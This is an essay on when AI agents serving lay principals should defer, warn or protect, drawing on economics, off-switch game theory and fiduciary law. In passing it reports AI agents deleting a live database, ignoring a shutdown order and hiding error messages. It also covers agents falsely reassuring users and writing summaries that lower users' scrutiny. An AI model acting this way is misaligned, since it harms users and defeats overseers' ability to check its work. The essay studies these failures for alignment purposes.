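# Aligning AI agents that serve people who cannot evaluate their work

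## The problem of serving someone who cannot judge the work

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a person as well as giving answers. For example, it can file a refund claim as well as explain how to file one. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) defines an agent more formally as a system that takes in information about its surroundings, reasons about it with some autonomy, and acts on goals a user has set. Such agents are now consumer products. Muse, which Meta launched in September 2026, can send emails, book travel, sell a car and lower a bill, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*.

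Many people who use AI agents cannot tell whether the agent did the job well. They may not know what a good insurance claim looks like, or which of two computer settings leaves their files exposed. How far should an agent obey such a person, when should it warn them, and should it ever stop them for their own good? These are questions for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The same questions have long arisen for doctors, lawyers, mechanics and financial advisers, whose clients cannot check their work, and there was a large literature on the subject before anyone built an AI agent.

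### Principals, agents and lay principals

Lawyers and economists call the person an agent acts for the "principal". *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, summarises US law, under which the relationship arises when a principal indicates that someone is to act for them, that person consents, and the principal keeps a right of control. The law then imposes fiduciary duties, which require the agent to serve the principal loyally and carefully. Cheong and colleagues doubt that any AI system can meet those duties. Regardless, they are right that AI agents are new in letting the person set the goal while the system chooses how to reach it. Older software needed an instruction for every step. An agent told to rearrange an afternoon around a dentist's appointment decides for itself which calendars to consult, whom to write to and what times to propose. The principal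 does not make those decisions and may never hear about them.

The principal is harder to identify with an AI agent than with a human adviser. The company that trained the model, the developer who built a product around it and the user who typed the request all shape what the agent does, and Cheong and colleagues conclude that the law has no settled way to decide which of them is the principal. When the question is whom the agent should obey, warn or protect, the principal is the user, because the user's money, time or health is at stake. The influence of the company and the developer is one reason an agent might serve the user badly.

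Economists began studying the principal-agent relationship because agents usually know things that their principals do not. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) describes the standard forms of this ignorance and applies them to AI. The principal may be unable to observe what the agent does (hidden action) or to assess its abilities before hiring it (hidden information). Or both parties may know what happened but be unable to prove it to a court (non-verifiability). LaCroix also stresses that an agent whose goals match its principal's exactly can still act against her wishes if the two know different things. So building an agent that earns no commission and has no aim except to help would not be enough.

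A lay principal is a principal who lacks the knowledge to judge whether the agent's work is good, even when shown it. Sharma (1997), in *Professional as agent*, argued that hiring a professional differs in kind from an owner employing a manager, the case agency theory had mostly studied. Sharma listed four things that restrain professionals from taking advantage of clients: their own self-control, the professional community, bureaucratic rules and the clients themselves. As a client, a lay principal can provide little restraint. AI agents also have no professional community in the ordinary sense, and Cheong and colleagues point out that no professional standard of care yet exists for them.

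A principal is "lay" if they lack the expertise to judge a particular task, however intelligent they are. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives the example of a non-technical chief executive who supervises a coding agent. The agent proposes to restructure the login software, then inspects the code and finds a hidden timing fault that the change would expose, causing occasional login failures under heavy use. The executive cannot inspect the code, so she cannot tell whether the change is wise. She would only see the failed logins and complaints some time later. But the agent does not know whether she cares more about reliability or speed. Lay principals and their agents normally each lack information that the other has, so neither "do as she says" nor "do what is best" is a complete instruction.

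### The gap in seeing and the gap in judging

A principal may be unable to judge an agent's work either because they don't see what the agent did or because they see it but can't tell whether it was good.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's live database during a freeze on changes. The incident, which Wang and colleagues recount, is a pure case of the gap in seeing, because the founder could judge that the deletion was bad but learned of it only after the agent had finished. Logs, receipts and approval prompts (requests that the user allow a single action before the agent takes it) all help with this gap, but they do much less about the gap in judging.

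*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with a piece of folk wisdom that illustrates the problem: if a mechanic replaces a part in your car, you should ask him to put the old one in the trunk. The old part proves that he replaced something, but most customers can't tell from its wear whether it needed replacing.

Suppose a customer pays a garage only if the car runs afterwards, and cannot observe the repair. A dishonest garage will make a minor repair and bill for a major one. It has no reason to do the major repair, which costs more and brings in the same money. If the customer insists on seeing the old parts, the garage can no longer bill for work it didn't do. Its best remaining fraud is to do a major repair the car doesn't need, as long as major repairs earn it more than minor ones. Better visibility has turned overcharging into overtreatment,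 and the customer, whose car works, still has no idea that anything went wrong.

Consumer agents now mostly show the customer only part of the work. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse asks for approval of more sensitive actions and lets lower-risk tasks proceed once the user has authorised them. Stripe, which handles payments for Muse's shopping, asks the consumer to approve the total of every purchase in the chat. This guards against unintended spending. But the total is the one feature of the purchase that almost anyone could judge unaided, and it doesn't show whether the agent bought the right thing or overlooked a better one.

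Economists call a good or service a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the category in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, with repairs as their typical example; medical treatment and a taxi ride through a strange city are others. They were adding to a classification by Phillip Nelson (1970), who sorted goods by when the buyer learns their quality. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, illustrate Nelson's two categories with clothes, which a buyer can inspect beforehand (search goods), and wine, which a buyer can judge only by drinking it (experience goods). The buyer of a credence good can usually tell whether the original problem persists, but not whether something cheaper or simpler would have fixed it. Whether something is a credence good also depends on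 the buyer, since a patient with medical training may face no credence problem at all. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), an experimental study of these markets, observes that language models are spreading quickly through the main credence-good fields.

The economics of credence goods applies to AI agents with one large adjustment, because it is chiefly a theory of fraud. Dulleck and Kerschbamer set aside differences in experts' ability to diagnose, which they consider less specific to credence goods, and ask when an expert who knows the right answer will act on it. An AI agent's competence is in doubt as well as its honesty, and a lay principal is no better able to detect an honest mistake than a fraud.

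### Why research on overseeing AI mostly concerns other people

AI researchers call a version of this problem scalable oversight, the challenge of enabling people to supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge unaided. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task needs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites both this definition and an earlier one from 2016, which is about making good use of limited human oversight in training. The main proposals give the weaker overseer more computing power, or have two capable systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cautions that these might not hold up for superhuman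 systems. To test such methods, Bowman and colleagues use a design called sandwiching, in which researchers choose a task where the model beats ordinary people but falls short of experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts then score the result.

The ordinary people in that design resemble lay principals in what they know, but their circumstances are quite different. They stand in for an AI developer's staff, whose job is to produce labels, ratings and criticisms from which a model can learn. Bowman and colleagues recruited their participants through a data-labelling company that handled qualification, training and pay. The participants could question the model however they liked, and if they got an answer wrong, the researchers learned from it and nobody lost money.

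The buyer of a consumer agent supervises it herself as it acts on her affairs, perhaps while she is distracted. Nobody selected or trained her for this, and no expert will check the result. A developer has thousands of ratings and can discard the bad ones, but she has only one transaction. She is also subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system produces and to overlook evidence against it. Older research on supervising machines does not closely match her case because, as Wang and colleagues note, it studied trained operators of equipment with fixed functions. One recent exception is *LLM Wardens* (2026), which applies the idea of scalable oversight to ordinary users. A second language model watches the user's conversation with a possibly untrustworthy one, and after each turn it either sends the user a private note or stays silent.

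Scalable oversight still matters to consumers, because a model trained under better supervision should make a better agent for everybody. But *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a leading AI company using these protocols in production. Even a well-trained agent will serve some principals who approve bad ideas, and somebody has to decide what the agent does in those cases.

### Three policies and $80,000

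Suppose a retired woman has $80,000 in a bank account that pays almost no interest. She asks an agent to move the money somewhere "safe that pays more".

The request is sensible. Agents could move household cash from accounts paying 0.1% to accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%, according to *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (PYMNTS, 2026). On her savings, that would raise the interest from $80 a year to between $2,640 and $4,000. The request is also realistic. *Plaid powers Meta's new AI agent, Muse* (McGuirk, 2026) announced that Muse users can connect their financial accounts and act on them through conversation, and *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (CBS News) reports that customers of major US banks have given personal agents access to their accounts without the banks' vetting. However, four of the largest banks let outside agents see accounts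 but not move money on their own, according to *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026). At one of those banks, she would have to authorise the transfer herself, so she would be sure to see it but would still have no help judging it.

The best-paying product the agent finds locks the money up for seven years, with heavy charges for leaving early. It may be "safe" if she means that she cannot lose her capital by waiting, but not if she means that the money will be there when the roof leaks. She may never have separated the two. The agent can read the contract, which she realistically cannot, but only she knows about her health, her roof and her relatives.

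The right choice depends heavily on what only she knows, as some invented figures show. Suppose the product pays one percentage point more than the best account with free withdrawals, and charges 8% to leave. If she stays the full seven years, she gains about $5,600, ignoring compound interest. If she has to leave halfway through, she gains $2,800 but pays $6,400 to leave, a net loss of $3,600. On average she comes out ahead unless the chance of needing the money early is above roughly 60%. That average makes the product look better than it is, because the loss comes when she is short of cash. Still, the locked product could be the right choice for a woman with a good pension and other savings.

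To **defer** is to do what the principal says, or to leave the decision to them. A deferring agent finds the best-paying product that counts as safe and buys it, either immediately or after she approves. Such an agent typically fails by carrying out a mistake. She asked for more interest and unknowingly got a seven-year commitment. Deferring is also harder when the instruction is vague, since the agent had to decide what "safe" meant before it could obey.

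To **warn** is to tell the principal of a risk or doubt and then let them decide. Here the agent would tell her that the top product ties up her money for seven years, that leaving early is expensive, and that another account pays a little less but lets her withdraw at any time. It would then act on her choice. When a warning fails, it is typically because she taps "continue", as she has on every other notice that month, or reads the words without understanding what they mean for her. A warning that asks whether she might need any of the money before the end of 2033 seems much more likely to work than one that asks her to weigh a schedule of exit charges, because it relies on knowledge she has rather than knowledge she lacks.

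To **protect** is to refuse, delay, limit or change an action for the principal's own good. The agent might decline to buy the locked product, hold the order for two days, put in only $20,000, or choose the account with free withdrawals instead. Protecting usually fails by overriding a sound choice. For example, her pension may cover all her expenses, and she may want the money out of reach of a son who borrows. In that case, an agent that steers her elsewhere without telling her costs her $800 a year, on the figures above.

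If an agent wrongly refuses to do what a user asks, she is unlikely ever to find out. People usually justify protecting her by saying that she cannot judge the work, but someone who cannot evaluate a financial product also cannot evaluate an agent's refusal to buy it. A mistake that the agent carries out will at least come to light, for example when her roof leaks and she asks for her money back.

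## Formal models of when an assistant should obey, ask or act

Whether an agent should defer to the woman with $80,000 depends partly on how her decisions compare with the agent's. Since 2016, computer scientists have studied that comparison with small mathematical games in which an assistant whose only goal is the person's good must choose between acting, asking and doing nothing.

### The off-switch game

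Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, set out the simplest version. An assistant is considering a single action, whose value to the person is U. If the action would help her, U is positive, and if it would hurt her, U is negative. She knows U, but the assistant has only a rough idea of it, in the form of a probability distribution. The assistant moves first and has three options:

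- It can act without asking, which yields U.
- It can stop, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches the assistant off, which yields 0.

The paper was about advanced AI systems that might resist being switched off. But as Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) emphasise in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, the game fits any case in which an agent can leave a decision to a human. It therefore also covers approval prompts, which let a user block a single action.

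If the person is rational, she approves the action exactly when U is positive. Waiting for her is then worth E[max(U, 0)], where E means the average over the assistant's beliefs. If the assistant decides alone, it acts when U is positive on average and stops otherwise, which is worth max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worth less than deciding alone, because she chooses the better option in each case, while the assistant has to make one choice for all the cases it can't tell apart. Waiting is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative.

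The seven-year savings product shows the size of the effect. It gained the woman $5,600 if she stayed to the end and lost her $3,600 if she had to leave halfway. If the agent puts the chance of her leaving at 30%, buying without asking is worth $2,840 on average. If she knows whether she will have to leave early and would refuse the product if so, asking is worth $3,920 on average, $1,080 more, because her refusal avoids the expected loss from leaving early.

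This result holds even for an assistant that is almost sure the action is good, though asking helps less as its confidence grows. An assistant that is completely certain has nothing to learn from her, so it should not ask if there is any chance she will decide wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the assistant has an incentive to defer because it is uncertain what she wants and she can choose according to what she wants. Their counterexample is a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch. A lay principal, unlike the toddler, knows where she wants to go, but she may be little better at judging whether the brakes are faulty.

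To allow for mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the rational person with a "noisily rational" one, who approves the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

Here β measures how error-prone she is. When β is close to zero she is rational, and when it is very large she might as well toss a coin. In between, she errs mostly when little is at stake. If the assistant's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of asking over the assistant's best alternative is

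Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

where π′(U) is how quickly her chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules what the assistant would have done alone. The second term is what her vetoes would cost if they struck at random, like lightning. The first is what the assistant gains because they are not random. If her answers don't respond to the action's real value at all, the first term is zero and asking never helps, however unsure the assistant is.

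In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an assistant was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Making it as unsure as possible might seem safest, since it would always ask, but this made it less useful. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

### What asking is worth

The bell curve and the formula for π are mathematical conveniences. Wängberg and colleagues showed that the assistant can do without them. It needs to know only how likely the action is to be good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and how often the person decides correctly in each of the two cases. (Their printed theorem puts the wrong probability on the loss, but the proof has the right one.)

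The following figures are an illustration. An agent's proposed action is wrong with probability 0.1. A wrong action loses $10,000 and a right one gains $1,000. Acting unasked is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $10,000 = −$100, so the agent should not act alone. Suppose it can ask someone who vetoes 80% of wrong actions and, by mistake, 5% of right ones. Asking is then worth

0.9 × 0.95 × $1,000 − 0.1 × 0.20 × $10,000 = $855 − $200 = $655

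Now suppose her catch rate, the share of wrong actions she stops, is 13.6%, the rate researchers measured in one experiment on people checking an AI system. On average, she still lets through $855 of gains but also $864 of losses, so asking is worth −$9. Leaving the task undone is worth zero, which is better than either asking or acting. Her catch rate would have to be at least 14.5% for asking to be worthwhile.

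More generally, let p be the chance that the action is wrong, L the loss if it is, and G the gain if it isn't. Let c be the person's catch rate, f the share of right actions she vetoes, and k the cost of asking her. Asking pays if it beats both alternatives:

- Asking beats acting alone if p × c × L > (1 − p) × f × G + k. The losses she prevents must exceed the gains she blocks by mistake, plus the cost of asking.
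- Asking beats leaving the task undone if (1 − p) × (1 − f) × G > p × (1 − c) × L + k. The gains she lets through must exceed the losses she lets through, plus the cost of asking.

The right policy therefore changes with the agent's accuracy, even if the person stays the same. With the same gains, losses and false vetoes as above, and no cost of asking, the values are as follows (to the nearest dollar):

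| Chance the action is wrong | Act unasked | Ask, 80% catch rate | Ask, 13.6% catch rate | Leave undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$100 | $655 | −$9 | $0 |
| 5% | $450 | $803 | $471 | $0 |
| 1% | $890 | $921 | $854 | $0 |

The good reviewer is worth asking in every row, but the weak one only in the middle row, where she adds about $20. Many people would charge more than that to read the prompt. When the agent is wrong less than about 3.5% of the time, the weak reviewer loses more money by vetoing correct actions than she saves by catching wrong ones.

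Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, show that if the cost k of asking is even slightly above zero, an assistant that is certain of what a person wants will never ask her, even if she is perfectly rational. Asking also achieves nothing if nobody is paying attention. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. Oversight happens only if the agent asks and the human oversees; otherwise the agent's action goes ahead. Someone who taps "continue" on every prompt has chosen to trust, so the agent's questions take up her time without leading to any mistakes being caught.

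All of this assumes that the agent knows its own error rate. An agent that is wrong 10% of the time but believes it is wrong only 1% of the time will value acting alone at $890, when doing so actually loses $100 on average. It would see no reason to ask the weak reviewer. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which an assistant learned a person's tastes from 30 noisy choices and then decided whether to ask her about a new option. Assistants that tracked their uncertainty sometimes asked, but an assistant that used only its best estimate of her tastes never did.

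### Learning what people want from what they order

An assistant can learn little from a person who can only approve or veto. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) instead let the person give repeated orders, and ask when a robot should follow them. The person and the robot again share the same goal. She knows how much she values each feature of an outcome, such as speed or safety, but the robot must infer these values from her orders. She is noisily rational, meaning that she is more likely to give better orders but sometimes gives bad ones. The probability of each order is proportional to e^(Q/β), where Q is the order's true value to her.

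Milli and colleagues define the robot's *obedience* as the probability that it does what she ordered. Its *autonomy advantage* is the extra value it produces, on average, compared with carrying out the order:

Δₙ = E[R(robot's action) − R(her order)]

where R is the value to her and n counts the rounds. An obedient robot always has an advantage of exactly zero, since it can never do better than its orders.

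Theorem 1 concerns the best possible robot. It averages over all the preferences she might have, weighted by how well each explains her orders so far, and then does whatever is best for that average. The theorem proves that Δₙ ≥ 0 in every round, and that the advantage is zero throughout only if the robot always obeys. Theorem 3 adds that the best robot always obeys if and only if the person is rational. Writing π*_R for the best robot's policy, π^O_R for blind obedience, π_H for the person's policy and π*_H for a rational person's, the result is

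π*_R = π^O_R ⟺ π_H = π*_H

Each order a person gives is evidence about her preferences as well as an instruction. If a traveller has asked for an aisle seat on twenty flights and asks for a middle seat on the next, with aisle seats free at the same price, a robot that remembers the earlier requests may reasonably suspect a mistake.

The less rational the person is, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, because the person's orders leave more room for improvement. But the robot also learns less from each order about what the person wants, so it needs more orders before it can tell a mistake from a preference. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, Milli and colleagues found that the advantage of disobeying settled at a higher level for less rational people but took longer to get there and could start out lower.

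This is awkward for agents that serve lay principals, because an agent learns most slowly about the people who would gain most from its disobedience. Many of their important decisions are also rare. Someone might give only two or three instructions in her lifetime about long-term savings. Data from other customers could help, but the agent would then be guessing what she wants from what people like her usually want.

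The theorems also assume that the robot's model of her contains everything she cares about. When Milli and colleagues removed features from the model, the robot disobeyed too often, and its advantage could fall below zero. An order that makes sense only because of a missing feature looks to the robot like a mistake. The woman with $80,000 may want her money locked up so that her son can't borrow it. If the agent's model covers only interest, risk and ease of withdrawal, it will conclude that she has misunderstood the product. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm, because the robot was more obedient than it needed to be at first but still reached the full advantage in the end.

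Milli and colleagues therefore recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now. They also propose a test for missing features. One simple type of robot should agree with almost any sensible first order, so if it would have disobeyed many first orders during a trial period, its model is probably wrong and it should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when no features were missing.

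The off-switch result can also fail when the assistant's model is wrong. In one game from Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a programming error gives the assistant the wrong idea of the person's values in 5% of cases. The assistant then ignores her instruction to shut down, which results in a loss of 50. This lowers the game's average value by 2.5, more than the maximum possible gain of 2.

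### When each side knows something the other does not

So far the person has always known the true value of the action, which is exactly what a lay principal doesn't know. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that works on only one of the two systems, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

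| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old system | +3 | −5 |
| She has the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, and she knows only which system she has, her best policy is to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, which is worth 1 on average. The assistant does better if it runs old-system code without asking, since the worst outcome is −1, and asks only about new-system code, which could crash her computer. This policy averages 7/4. So a loyal assistant working for a perfectly rational person should sometimes act without her approval.

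The average payoff would be higher if the assistant could tell her which system the code was for, which the basic game doesn't allow. If she understood, she would approve the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that one side can safely decide alone if it knows everything relevant that the other knows, and that if one side can pass on everything it has seen, the other can decide. This result is the best formal argument for warning lay principals, but it depends on their being able to use what the agent tells them. If the woman doesn't know which operating system she has, telling her that the code requires version 2.0 doesn't help.

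Giving the user more information can have unexpected effects. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always ask if the user knows only the first digit of her version number, but less often if she knows the full number. Her better information makes a question more valuable in the dangerous case, and asking only in that case tells her which case she is in. Many people won't notice such a signal, so Garber and colleagues also model a user who ignores what the assistant's decision to ask implies, and find that extra information can make the results worse for her.

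Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) show in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that a loyal assistant would sometimes hide information. In one example, a user chooses between two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her a full manual, which says which setting is better and by how much, or a short summary, which says only which is better. She is noisily rational, so she chooses more carefully when more seems to be at stake. With the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4 and averages about 3.93. With the manual, she is careless when the difference is only 1 and averages about 3.86.

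The gain is tiny and depends on assuming that people choose more reliably when the stakes look higher. A simulation in the same paper has larger implications. A shopper chose among five products, and the assistant could hide some of them. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding as many as it could, in effect choosing for her, even though it knew less about the products than she did. As her choices improved, the assistant did best by hiding fewer.

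Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant never needs to hide anything from a person who chooses optimally if it can tell her what it knows. They add that in practice telling her takes time and she may not understand. But a shopper whose assistant shows her one product out of five cannot tell whether it left out the other four because they were bad for her or because they were bad for the seller. The model excludes the second possibility by assuming that the assistant is loyal, which no real customer can assume.

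The payoffs in these games also depend only on outcomes and give no weight to a person's interest in making her own choices. The games therefore cannot distinguish soft paternalism, which interferes with choices that may be uninformed, from hard paternalism, which overrides informed ones.

If loyalty and uncertainty don't guarantee that an agent will defer, developers could reward deference directly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes this approach and proves that a small set of built-in goals is enough to keep an agent correctable in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. Such an agent would keep a lay principal's off switch working, but this wouldn't make her better at judging when to use it.

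### Mistakes that depend on what the agent reports

The noisily rational person is a poor model of a lay principal. She vetoes a harmful action more than half the time, so no value of β can give her a catch rate of 13.6%. She is also less likely to approve a harmful action the more it would lose her. If β is $1,000, she approves an action that would lose her $1,000 about 27% of the time, but one that would lose her $10,000 only about once in 22,000 times. Real financial products often reverse this pattern, because the contracts that can do the most damage tend to be harder to read than a grocery order.

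A lay principal's errors also tend to be systematic. Someone who has never heard of exit charges will pick the highest advertised rate every time. Milli and colleagues' robot would take that consistency as evidence that she doesn't mind locking up her money, and further orders would make it more confident. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people are not noisily rational, and point to research on modelling people with false beliefs.

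*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers a person who has to pick between two options that she cannot compare. She may choose one today and the other tomorrow without making an error, but an assistant will take her inconsistency for irrationality. In the models above, the assistant defers less to less rational people. A consumer who can't yet say how she would trade interest against access to her money might therefore lose some control over it, when she needs a chance to say that she hasn't decided.

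The most serious omission is that a lay principal's judgment depends on what the agent tells her. In the off-switch game, her chance of approving an action depends only on the action's true value, but in practice she sees a summary, usually written by the agent. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies part of this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare examples of a model's behaviour and the model learns to produce what they prefer. If people see only part of what the model did, this method rewards work that looks good to them.

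Lang and colleagues prove that when the behaviour that looks best differs from the behaviour that is best, the model goes wrong in at least one of two ways. It may lead people to overrate its work more than the best behaviour would, which they call deceptive inflation. Or it may sacrifice real value to stop people underrating its work, which they call overjustification. In their examples, an assistant installs software and a person reads the log. If she rarely suspects that a clean log conceals a failure, the assistant learns to hide error messages. If she suspects this too readily, it learns to produce long logs that she would rather not read. A layperson has little basis for judging how suspicious to be.

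The researchers also tried training that accounted for what the person couldn't see. It produced the best behaviour in three of four toy cases where ordinary training had failed, but it needed an accurate model of her beliefs. Their analysis leaves out what an agent says about its own work, though they mention the example of an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures her that they are growing.

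The catch rate in the worked example is therefore partly under the agent's control. Suppose a company trains its agent on customers' approvals, and the agent learns to write summaries that lower the catch rate from 80% to 13.6%. Its proposals are wrong as often as before, but customers now approve 94% of them instead of 87.5%, so the agent has improved by the company's measure. Meanwhile, the value of asking has fallen from $655 to −$9.

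## Legal duties of those who act for people who cannot check them

In most of the games in the previous section, the assistant is loyal and the question is when it should obey. Someone who hires a lawyer or a fund manager cannot assume loyalty, and often cannot check for it afterwards. The law's main response is the fiduciary duty. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) traces the idea back to Hammurabi's Code. Courts now apply it to trustees, company directors, doctors, lawyers and others, and some scholars and a US senator want to extend it to AI agents or the companies behind them.

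### Why some advisers owe more than honesty

A shopkeeper must not lie to customers but need not tell them that the shop next door is cheaper. A fiduciary buying on a customer's behalf would have to say so. Benthall and Shekman describe two justifications for this difference. The more common one is based on the client's vulnerability. Patients trust doctors with their bodies and investors trust advisers with their savings, which gives doctors and advisers the power to harm them.

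The other justification, from legal scholars who use economics, does not rely on morality. A client who tried to write a contract covering everything her adviser might do would never finish it, and enforcing it would cost more than the advice was worth. A general duty of loyalty and care fills the gaps with the terms the two would have agreed to if bargaining were free. The adviser charges more to make up for the opportunities he gives up, and the client can hire him without first learning his field. This argument fits AI agents well, because an instruction like "somewhere safe that pays more" leaves out nearly all the terms a contract would need.

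Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, looks for three features in a relationship: one party's discretion over interests central to the other's welfare, the other's inability to protect herself, and her growing reliance. On Lange's account, such a relationship becomes fiduciary when the first party undertakes, openly or by implication, to act in the other's interest. Power over someone's interests does not create a fiduciary duty by itself, since employers have power over employees. Trustees give the undertaking by taking up the role. In less formal cases, according to Benthall and Shekman, courts may ask whether the adviser cultivated the client's trust, claimed to be an expert and gave advice on which she relied completely.

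### Loyalty, care, candour and obedience

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of US common law that courts often follow, sets out what human agents owe their principals. The first duty is loyalty, which requires agents to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. They may not take benefits from third parties through their position, deal with the principal as an opposing party, compete with her, or use her property or confidential information for themselves or anyone else.

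In an example from *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), you send an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000, and he finds them for $9,000. He is not allowed to bill you for $10,000 and keep the difference, even though you would have the widgets you wanted at the price you expected.

A person can breach the duty of loyalty without causing harm. Lange's example is a trustee who puts trust money into a venture from which she personally profits. She is in breach even if the venture succeeds. This strictness helps people who cannot judge the work. A court needs only an adviser's accounts to decide whether the adviser secretly took a commission on a retired woman's seven-year savings product, whereas it would need to know her finances, health and plans to decide whether the product was right for her.

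The duty of care requires a fiduciary to use competent and informed judgment in the client's affairs. Lange stresses that this includes a duty to find things out, so a fiduciary who could have learned something relevant and didn't is in breach even if the decision turns out well. This would be demanding for a company with millions of users. Suppose a third of the customers whose agents bought long-term savings products paid to leave early. The company could see that pattern even though no single customer could, and on Lange's view it would have to look for it.

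Candour requires the fiduciary to disclose the facts that the client needs to protect her interests. Under the Restatement, the principal can also consent to a conflict of interest that would otherwise be disloyal, if the agent acts in good faith, deals fairly and discloses every material fact he knows or should know would affect her judgment. He may leave out facts that she has indicated she doesn't wish to know. Her consent must concern a particular transaction, or a type of transaction she could expect in the ordinary course of things, so a blanket waiver is not enough. However, these conditions do not require her to understand what the agent discloses, so the rule is much more useful to an expert principal than to a lay one.

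Finally, agents must stay within their authority and comply with all lawful instructions. An agent has authority to do what he reasonably believes the principal wants, given what she has said and done. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent told to spend up to $100 sending a document that must arrive by 10 a.m. One carrier charges $95, and another, which the agent has reason to think is less reliable, charges $75. He may reasonably choose the more expensive carrier. If he spends $150, he may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

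An agent's authority depends on what the principal wishes, and the agent must obey even unwise instructions. If he thinks she is making a mistake, he can tell her so. He can also resign, since either side may end the relationship at any time, even if their contract provides otherwise. But he can't quietly do something better instead. The law of agency therefore mostly requires agents to defer to their principals and warn them, and gives agents very little power to protect them from their own mistakes.

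An agent's authority ends when changed circumstances should lead him to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If the woman with $80,000 orders the seven-year product on Monday and her agent reads on Tuesday that her roof has collapsed, the agent should stop and ask her. The rule protects her based on what she would want rather than what the agent thinks is good for her.

### How lawyers and clients divide decisions

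Lawyers follow more detailed rules, because their clients have to make decisions about matters they may barely understand. Rule 1.2 in the American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021) lets the client decide the objectives of the case and requires the lawyer to consult her about the means. The lawyer may take steps that the job implicitly authorises, such as choosing which documents to request. Rule 1.4 requires the lawyer to explain matters well enough for the client to make informed decisions.

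The rule names certain decisions that belong to the client, including whether to settle, even though the lawyer nearly always knows better what the case is worth. The client decides because a settlement ends the dispute for good, and because whether $50,000 now is better than a chance of $200,000 in two years depends on the client's debts, patience and tolerance for risk. Locking up savings for seven years is a similar decision, so an agent might choose the bank and fill in the forms by itself but should leave the length of the commitment to her, however much more it knows about savings products.

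The D.C. Bar acknowledges in its comment on the rule that lawyers sometimes cannot clearly distinguish objectives from means, and it describes many cases as a joint undertaking. It also says lawyers need not pursue an aim or use a method merely because the client wishes it. Lawyers are therefore freer to decline than the general law of agency suggests, but they decline openly, and the client can look for another lawyer.

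Rule 1.14 comes closest in the scheme to giving lawyers a power to protect clients. In the version adopted by the Supreme Court of Missouri, *Client Under Diminished Capacity* (2007), a lawyer may take protective action if he reasonably believes that the client has diminished capacity, faces substantial harm unless someone acts, and cannot adequately act in her own interest. The action must also be reasonably necessary, and the lawyer must keep the relationship as normal as possible. The Nebraska Judicial Branch warns in its comment that appointing a guardian can be more expensive or distressing for the client than her situation warrants, and that raising doubts about her capacity could lead to her being committed to an institution. The American Bar Association has since renamed the rule "Client with Decision-Making Limitations", as Stanley (2026) notes in *Proposed Amendments to Michigan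 Rule of Professional Conduct 1.14 and Its Comments*.

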